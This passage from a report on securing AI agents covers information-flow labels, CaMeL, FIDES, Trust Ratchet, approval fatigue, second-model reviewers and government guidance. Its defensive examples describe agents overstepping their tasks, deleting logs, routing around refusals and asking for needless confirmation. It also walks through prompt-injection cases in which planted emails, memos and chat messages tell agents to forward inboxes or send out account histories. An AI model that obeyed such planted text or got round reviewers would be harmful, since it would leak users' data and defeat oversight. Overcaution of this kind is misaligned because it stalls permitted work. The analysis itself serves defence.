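Meta's example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that receives a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the inbox. The developer can stop the attack by letting Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment with no real inbox, or by having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. The level 2 email agent described earlier uses the last option.

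A designer can apply this rule before building anything, but it is coarse, since an agent either has a property or doesn't. Meta does allow an agent to switch properties while it is running. For example, it could browse the web and fill in forms without any private data, then permanently turn off outside communication before it opens internal systems.

The rule addresses only prompt injection, and Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it doesn't solve. The rule also protects the agent's owner better than it protects outsiders. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project without needing any of the institute's private data.

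### Labels for secrecy and reliability

Meta's one-way switch is a special case of an idea from the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a model of secrecy for US military computers in which a program can't read data above its clearance or copy secrets into a less secret file. Kenneth Biba reversed the rule to protect reliability, so that doubtful data can't flow into records that people depend on.

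For agents, the useful version is one in which the limits move. Each piece of data has a label, a mark kept outside the model that records how secret and how reliable the data is. The run has labels too, and they change whenever it reads something. If a run with secrecy $s$ and reliability $r$ reads data with secrecy $s_d$ and reliability $r_d$, its new labels are

$$s' = \max(s, s_d), \qquad r' = \min(r, r_d).$$

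The run may send information only to a channel cleared for secrecy $s'$, and it may take a consequential action only if $r'$ is high enough.

Suppose Priya's agent is looking into a supplier's complaint about a late payment. It reads the company's ledger and the supplier's email, then tries to send the account history to an address in that email.

| Step | Run's secrecy | Run's reliability | May it email an outsider? | May it change a supplier's record? |
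|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Public | High | Yes | Yes |
| 1. Reads the ledger (secret, reliable) | Secret | High | No | Yes |
| 2. Reads the supplier's email (public, unreliable) | Secret | Low | No | No |
| 3. Tries to send the account history | Secret | Low | Refused | No |

Reading a public email in step 2 doesn't make the run public again, because the ledger is still in the model's context. If the agent had written to the supplier before opening the ledger, the same rules would have allowed the message.

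A single scale from public to secret is too simple for most companies, because payroll and legal advice have different readers. The label can instead list who may read the data. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, combine this with a scale of trust. When a run with permitted readers $R$ reads data with readers $R_d$, only people on both lists remain:

$$R' = R \cap R_d.$$

The run may then send a message to a group of recipients $Q$ only if $Q \subseteq R'$.

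These rules treat everything the model writes as if it depended on everything the model has read. That is often too strict, since a reply about parking probably doesn't depend on the ledger. But we can't reliably trace which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so any guarantee has to assume that all of them did.

The labels also have to stay outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model enforces a rule correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They studied 11 real attacks on AI products, including Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and classed most of them as violations of secure information flow.

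### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet in Silverlock's Agent Access Model removes permissions after named events instead of using general labels. In the nightly reconciliation example, this happens in the following order:

1. The scheduler starts the task. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch a report from the payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a fixed-format result in the finance team's chat.
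2. The harness fetches the report. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness doesn't yet show it to the model.
3. The task moves from a "Baseline" state to a "Restricted" one. The harness cancels outdated work, and the network closes connections to the processor. The agent keeps only the two ledger reads and the finance post.
4. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new state, and the harness then releases the report to the model.
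5. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them tells it to attach the full account history to a support case.
6. The agent tries to open the case, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses as well.

The harness has to apply the restrictions before it shows the model the report. If it removed the outside connections one second later, an agent that runs several operations at once could send the report out during that second, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. So if any enforcement point fails to confirm that the restrictions are in place, the harness withholds the report and that night's reconciliation fails.

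This order is awkward because the support operation exists to deal with exceptions, but the agent loses that operation before it can read the report. If the agent then finds a real discrepancy, somebody has to authorise a new task to raise it with the processor. A task that receives the protected data also starts restricted, unless an authorised step has lowered the data's classification.

Silverlock names three ways data can still leak: an attacker may control an approved destination, the output format may allow too much, or data may take a route that neither the harness nor the network covers. The finance post contains only a status and some totals, which leaves little room for stolen data. But the memo could still cause the model to report that two ledgers match when they don't. The ratchet mainly limits where data can go, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. It also depends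 on the policy classifying the report as protected.

### One-way labels can leave an agent stuck

Labels that only tighten are a problem because an agent reads a lot of outside text in a working day. An office assistant that reads one stranger's email in the morning may be unable to do anything consequential for the rest of the session.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how one-way labels and policy checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks used to test Progent and SEAgent. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks. With the labels and checks, it completed 20%, even without an attack.

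Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading can't lift a block on sending, because each read leaves the labels as they are or tightens them. Instead, somebody can approve that particular call, or trusted software can remove the sensitive parts of the data.

The agent can also read risky data in a separate branch, which is APPA's main contribution. A temporary copy of the run reads the stranger's email, takes on the email's labels, and returns only an answer from a fixed list, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The main run keeps its permissions. In its tests, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of legitimate work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. A manipulated branch can still choose the wrong answer from the list, so a company has to decide which answers it can safely act on.

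### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids the problem by never showing outside data to the model that plans. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to tell Bob about a meeting at three o'clock. The privileged model writes a short program that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the messages, and sends the text to that address. The privileged model never sees the messages. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers.

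Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, along with an instruction to forward every message in the channel. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. The program could still use the false address, since finding an address is one of its steps. CaMeL therefore checks a policy before each tool call, and the policy can block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

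*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks. They also describe a leak that labels don't catch. If a program reads a secret number and fetches a public web page that many times, anyone who can see the page's visitor log can learn the number, even though no single request contains it.

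CaMeL's plan doesn't depend on outside data, which is also the system's main limitation. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the privileged model has to write the program before any model has read the list.

### FIDES hides data until the agent needs it

Costa and colleagues developed FIDES, a more flexible system, at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the run's labels more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

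For example, a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails, which are stored in a variable. It receives the name of a second variable that holds the summary, and passes that name to the Slack tool. FIDES replaces the name with the summary when it makes the call, so the planning model never reads the summary.

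The planning model can also open a variable, but the run then takes on the data's labels and may lose permissions. It may lose fewer if it instead asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and looks only at the answer. That answer is one bit, which is too small to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

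| Task area | No policy checks | One-way labels with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Against the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded, whether or not the system hid data in variables. Without the checks, FIDES still allowed 21 attacks. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the data let the agent complete some tasks that the checks alone would have blocked. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

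The result of zero is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to compare designs, but a company doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will write. If it labels a field as trusted and someone plants an instruction there, FIDES will pass the instruction to the planning model.

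Many of the lost tasks are ones the policy was meant to block. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent finds. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside, but a genuine bill would get the same labels as a forged one.

Labels also don't show whether the model is reasoning well. One task was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious without reading the description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had relied only on trusted fields, such as the amount and date.

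### Newer designs and what they recover

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, Microsoft's successor to FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its planning model the policies, so the model can run into restrictions it could have avoided. Prudentia gives the model the policies and requires it to justify opening any variable. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

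Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. That saves effort, but the user vouches for everything in the email, including any line they missed. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch malicious requests, so their results don't show how often people would miss one.

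CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL program before it starts. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer, and the agent's program omits that step. CaMeL would detect the omission only when the program reached the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues use a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the program, to find the omission beforehand and give the planning model feedback on what to fix. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

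CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

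An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious site through a click that was already in the plan. A policy can easily restrict a tool called "send email", but clicks are harder to restrict because a click at some point on the screen could do almost anything.

### Labels that disappear between agents

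A system of several agents can fail even if CaMeL protects each one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents handling a request to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent had the applications summarised and put the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications.

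The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. It had trusted text as an instruction that was untrusted data for the previous two agents. Much the same thing went wrong in the invoice case discussed earlier, where a finance agent paid because of a sentence in an email.

The fix is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinator can write "send the attached text to Julie", but the interpreter keeps tool output out of that instruction. The attached summary goes through the data channel with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees it.

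Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, with 949 attack cases for each setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channels. The team turned off CaMeL's data policies, so these results cover attacks that add new actions, not attacks that corrupt the data in permitted actions.

The loss in task completion was larger than the remaining risk might seem to justify. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

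Even without protection, the strongest models resisted most of these attacks, which succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company could reasonably doubt that preventing such rare successes is worth losing 13 points of useful work.

The benchmark uses fixed attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The trade is therefore worthwhile for an agent that moves money or handles medical records, but much less so for one that sorts newsletters.

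### When several people share an agent

Labels seem to solve the problem of Alice and Bob, who share an agent but have different permissions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chen can read a discussion, and only Alice and Dana can read the revenue report. A summary that draws on both has the readers

$$\{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}, \text{Chen}\} \cap \{\text{Alice}, \text{Dana}\} = \{\text{Alice}\},$$

so the system gives it to Alice and withholds it from Bob. If the agent stores the summary, the label stays with it, and the system checks it again when Bob asks a question.

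But the list of readers shrinks quickly. If the agent also reads a legal memo that only Bob and Chen may open, nobody is left on the list. Alice, Bob and Chen could each open some of the sources, but the agent can't give its answer to any of them. An agent in a busy team channel could reach this point within an hour.

A company can give each person a separate run, so that the agent answers Bob without access to what it read for Alice. But then the agent can't build up shared knowledge of the team's work, and that knowledge is often the reason for putting it in the channel. Or the company can limit the agent to sources that everyone in the channel may open, but then one new member with few permissions makes it less useful to everyone else.

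Reliability is a problem too. When the agent reads the channel for Alice, Bob's messages may be instructions from a colleague or just text to summarise. If the agent treats them as instructions, Bob can use Alice's access, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that carries permissions all the way through searching, writing, storing and delivering an answer.

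Letting the model decide what each person should see would be much easier. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in 125 simulated office scenarios. In each, an agent wrote to someone on its user's behalf. The agent typically found four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that they shouldn't see, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept.

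The nine models, from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The worst, Grok-3, leaked 26.7% of the sensitive items. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of violations but passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive material reduced its violations from 27.8% to 21.3% of cases, but also reduced the share of needed information it passed on from 93% to 81%.

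Fu and colleagues studied agents with one user each, so their figures don't measure leaks between people who share an agent. Newer models may also be more careful. But a shared agent has to make the same kind of judgement for several people at once, which is unlikely to be easier.

The scenarios also show why labels alone won't be enough. In CI-Work, sensitive and harmless information often appears in the same meeting transcript. Labelling the whole transcript would block the part the recipient needs, and labelling each sentence would require a person or another model to judge every one. Until sentence labelling works reliably, the safer choice is to give a shared agent only documents that everyone in the channel can already open, and to answer other questions in a separate run for the person who asked.

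## When should a person or a second model review an action?

Priya's company can't list in advance which supplier payments will be wrong, so the policy engine has to send some of them to a reviewer instead of allowing or blocking them itself. The company has to decide which actions are worth reviewing, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

### A rule for choosing what to review

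A review is worth having if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $H$ the harm it would do, and $u$ the share of that harm that nobody could undo later. Let $d$ be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of the review, including the wait. The company should review the action beforehand if

$$d \times p \times u \times H > c.$$

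A review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs, so a rare error can justify one when a common error doesn't. Suppose an agent makes £4,000 payments and sends one in 500 to the wrong account, and the money is never recovered. The expected loss is £8 per payment. A clerk who catches half the errors saves £4 per payment, so a £1 check is worthwhile. Suppose the agent also misnames one file in 20. Each mistake would cause £10 of confusion, but anyone can undo 99% of that in seconds. The same clerk would save only a quarter of a penny per file, so a £1 check isn't worthwhile, even though the agent is 25 times more likely to get a file name wrong than a payment.

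The quality of the review matters as much as the stakes. If the clerk approves payments with little scrutiny and catches only 5% of the wrong ones, the check saves 40p, which is less than the £1 it costs.

Companies seldom know $p$, especially for a new kind of task or one that involves a stranger's text, so the cautious approach is to assume it is high. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent system in which a model asks for approval if an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, or if the model is unsure. But uncertainty is a good reason to ask only if the reviewer can resolve it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, therefore also considers whether anyone can verify the action and how much time there is. If the reviewer can't tell a good action from a bad one, it is better to refuse the action or break it into smaller steps.

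The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to a loss the company couldn't survive. An agent shouldn't have permission to take any action that could cause such a loss, however good the reviewer is.

Errors that spread are a reason to review more. For example, an agent might record the wrong bank details for a supplier, and later payments would then rely on that record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts this into a formula. If $a$ is the share of actions without review, $h$ the expected harm from one of them and $\beta$ the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is

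$$C(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a).$$

When errors don't spread ($\beta = 0$), the company should review everything if $h > c$ and nothing if $h < c$. When they do spread and $h < c$, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In one example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best choice is still to review about a fifth of the actions. The formula treats all actions as alike and reviewers as perfect. In practice, a company would spend those reviews on the actions that later work depends on.

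People may need to review only a small share of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by other companies' software, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and looked at each one separately, so it could have missed damage that builds up over many calls. But if the figure is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and interrupt people less than once in 100 actions. The company can write this requirement into the agent's trust level. The six agencies' joint guidance also ties approval to the stakes.

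### Before the act, after a delay, or afterwards

Of the three, only blocking an action until somebody approves it works against a data leak. Silverlock points out that an agent with access to a database and the internet can read a table and send it out before a control designed for human speed reacts. Restoring the database afterwards doesn't undo the leak. However, blocking stops the work whenever the reviewer is unavailable.

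A delay lets the work continue. The agent could queue its supplier payments until five o'clock, and Priya could cancel any of them before then. This also leaves time for other evidence to arrive, such as a call from the supplier. But if nobody checks the queue, the payments go out, whereas a payment that needed approval would not go out until someone approved it. A delay therefore suits actions that are probably right, and only if somebody checks the queue.

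Checking afterwards takes the least effort and is often good enough for a coding agent, since a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. It requires a working undo, a backup that the agent can't delete, and somebody who notices the mistake in time. An early error can still spoil hours of later work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result.

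People who use coding agents mix these approaches. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69% said they step in while the agent is working and 52% said they check the result at the end. As people gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to watching the agent work. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, ran it with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it can't reverse actions such as sending an email.

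### Can the agent decide when to ask?

The simplest way to apply the rule is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. In a September study reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times.

GPT-6 Astra took the words "please execute this" as approval and never refused outright. By contrast, Opus 5 asked for unnecessary confirmation in 28% of its answers on harmless tasks, and DeepSeek did so in 63%. Opus 5 still let through 90% of the disguised attacks, and DeepSeek let through 95%.

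The scoring behind those last figures is stricter than it looks, because Jing counted a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead. That is a fair assumption when no person is present and the agent might approve its own request, but an attentive person would have refused some of those requests. The models were also inconsistent, with their five answers to the same case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A company can't build a dependable review process on answers that vary this much, so something outside the model has to determine when to ask for approval.

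### Separating the roles

Jing's own design uses fixed code to make that decision and divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate with 17 rules returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor runs only what the gate or a person has approved, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the gate denies the action.

Each approval works only once and covers the exact contents of the file about to run. This is the same idea as freezing Priya's payment before the policy engine checks it. When Jing had the executor check the file's contents again just before running it, the system blocked 90% of tampering and misused approvals, up from 61%.

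Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, including normal work, openly dangerous commands, disguised attacks and deliberate faults. The table shows four of the versions.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules about the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

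The sandbox, which limits where the agent's programs can write, produced the last large improvement but also caused all the lost usefulness. It blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks because the gate allowed work in places where the sandbox did not. A company could recover some of these tasks by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of allowed places.

The 7.7% figure warrants more caution than the rest because Jing didn't run every case in the real sandbox. It comes from a behavioural model, which is a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would do. One false assumption was that the sandbox would block some commands that only read files. This led to an initial estimate of 20.4% for wrong refusals, which Jing corrected by reviewing each case. Another false assumption was that a sandbox that refuses to write a file would also refuse to delete it.

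Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect, which is close to the predicted total, but mostly by coincidence. The behavioural model had predicted 3.0% for those 66 attacks, and none of the attacks that had an effect were among the five it expected to succeed out of the 94. A direct comparison gives better evidence for the sandbox, since switching it off let through 45 of 88 attacks that it had stopped.

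The study covers one computer and one researcher's own design. It also provides little evidence about human review, because nobody was there to answer when the gate returned "ask".

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, and Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

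Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, even though it doesn't get tired. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether anyone notices.

Anthropic had a research firm test whether people would refuse a dangerous command while working with a coding agent. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make its automatic reviewer the default.

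Self-reports show a similar but weaker pattern. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "defeats the point of being faster".

Some people turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. A company that adds prompts to be safe may therefore end up with less review.

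Fatigue also makes past approvals unreliable evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference. If a system turns 50 hurried approvals into a standing permission, it will keep allowing actions that the user never considered carefully.

The people in Yan's experiment who judged every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of the unnecessary actions. They had only 18 requests to read, and each named the data, recipient or amount in plain language. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but a company can both limit the number of requests and word them plainly.

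### What the reviewer has to see

Most real approval prompts are much less helpful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that commercial products usually ask for approval by showing a raw command on a single line. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a real decision.

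Suppose Priya's agent requests approval to pay an invoice. A prompt that shows only a command and an invoice number doesn't give Priya enough information to judge the request. A useful prompt would show that the payment is £1,800 to Harlow Print, that the account number came from an email this morning and isn't on file, and that the payment can't be reversed once it is sent. The harness should build this prompt from the frozen request, not from the model's description of it.

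The prompt should also remind the reviewer what the task was. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they looked harmful than by whether they were part of the task. That may be fine for a phone call, but an agent can exceed its task in ways that look just as harmless.

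Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether and how an action can be undone. They also want users to be able to refuse more precisely. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A user should be able to choose between "don't open this file" and "don't do anything that needs what is in this file".

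Approving a plan instead of each step can make review more thoughtful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the company still needs fixed limits on each action.

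### A second model as the reviewer

Because human reviewers tire, several companies now give most reviews to another model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Codex, its coding agent. Most actions stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. When Codex tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from Codex because an agent trying to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle.

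In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90% of actions in which the agent overstepped on its own and 99% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

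The coding-tool company Cursor uses a similar reviewer that is stricter when the stakes are higher. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. The reviewer can open a script before judging the command that runs it, which a hurried person rarely does. Research on AI control proposes, in general terms, that more trusted models review the work of less trusted ones.

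A second model helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01,$$

or 1% of bad actions. But if the same 8% of bad actions fool both reviewers, both miss 8%. Out of 1,000 bad actions, 80 get through instead of 10, although each reviewer has the same score as before.

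Ghanem gives the general formula for a model that writes code and another that checks it, and the same arithmetic applies to two reviewers. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be their chances of missing a particular bad action. On average over all bad actions,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[m_1]\,E[m_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(m_1, m_2).$$

The covariance is positive when actions that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other. In the example, it is 0.07, which makes up most of the 8%.

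Different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In that study, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Neither study is about approving agents' actions, but both give good reason not to assume that a reviewer from another company is independent. Ghanem notes that models from different vendors often learn from the same public text.

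In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the human testers saw, and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the model's. As a rough estimate, adding the human check to the model's would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%.

That result is poor mostly because the testers missed so much. Even if their errors had been fully independent, the figure would have fallen only to about 9.5%. A second reviewer therefore has to miss few problems, as well as make different errors from the first. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they get few enough requests to read them properly.

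Before relying on a second reviewer, a company can measure how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. It can plant known bad actions in a test, count how many each reviewer misses, and compare the number both miss with the number expected if their mistakes were independent. If the overlap is large, a different kind of check will probably help more than another model. Fixed code that compares an account number with the supplier list doesn't share a language model's blind spots, though it catches only mismatched account numbers. A person can also be a different kind of check, but Ghanem points out that someone who reads the model's verdict first is no longer independent of it. For a large payment, Priya should therefore review the invoice and account details and make her decision before she learns whether the model approved.

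## How do companies and governments apply these principles to agents?

Government agencies and the companies that sell AI agents largely agree on how to secure them. Both recommend giving each agent its own identity, access that expires, and limits that the model can't override. They differ more on what work agents should do. In May 2026, six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. By July, an agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and software submitted for review.

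Good figures on what organisations do are rare. Published advice isn't evidence that anyone follows it, and a security setting protects only the customers who turn it on.

### Advice from six government agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies group the risks of agents into five kinds:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, as with the procurement agent described earlier.
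- Design and configuration risks come from a poor setup. For example, if a system checks a support agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over a connected tool can still use them.
- Behaviour risks come from what the agent chooses to do. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents. One agent may invent an answer that the next agent treats as fact.
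- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out which one caused the mistake.

These kinds of risk overlap. The agencies' main example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because it can write almost anywhere on the system. This is another confused deputy, and narrower access would have prevented the damage, since an agent doesn't need to delete logs to install patches.

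The agencies want every agent to be a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a register of its agents, regularly checks it against the agents actually running, and refuses access to any that aren't on it. An organisation that does this can shut out one faulty agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

Several agents should approve an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve one with high stakes. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. For example, if an agent asks to delete logs, the system holds the request until a person has reviewed it.

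The rule for moderate stakes is the weakest part of this advice, because language models often make the same mistakes as each other. The rule would be stronger if it required at least one check that doesn't rely on a model.

The agencies also recommend that organisations give a new agent little access and independence at first, add more as they learn how it behaves, and take some away after failures.

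### Low-risk tasks and actual use

According to the guidance, organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should consider whether they could drop a repetitive task before automating it.

Yet the guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. It also explains how to approve high-impact actions such as system resets, which an organisation following the low-risk rule would never give to an agent. The agencies probably mean the rule as their preferred policy for now, and the rest as advice for organisations that go further anyway. But a manager could use the same document to justify either keeping agents to low-risk tasks or giving them high-impact ones.

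Anthropic provides the clearest figure on use. In July 2026, Clinton reported that an internal agent had written more than 50% of the code in the company's pull requests (proposed changes to its software). Changing a company's software is generally not a low-risk task, but Anthropic reduces the risk with the temporary machines and human review described earlier. The figure covers only Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so it doesn't show how much other companies use them.

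Survey results need even more careful interpretation. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that this is far too slow for agents. The argument is reasonable, but the figure covers insider incidents in general, and companies may stop an agent faster or more slowly.

Many companies are also adding agents before they have finished applying zero trust to their employees. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security specialist who has worked for the US government, places most organisations between the first two stages of an official four-stage maturity model, but gives no figures to support this opinion. If it is right, many companies will struggle to give agents narrow access. A credential for a single task offers little protection if an old database also accepts a password that 20 programs share.

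### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic asks before it approves an agent:

1. What will the agent read that an outsider could have written or changed?
2. What can it do, and on whose behalf?
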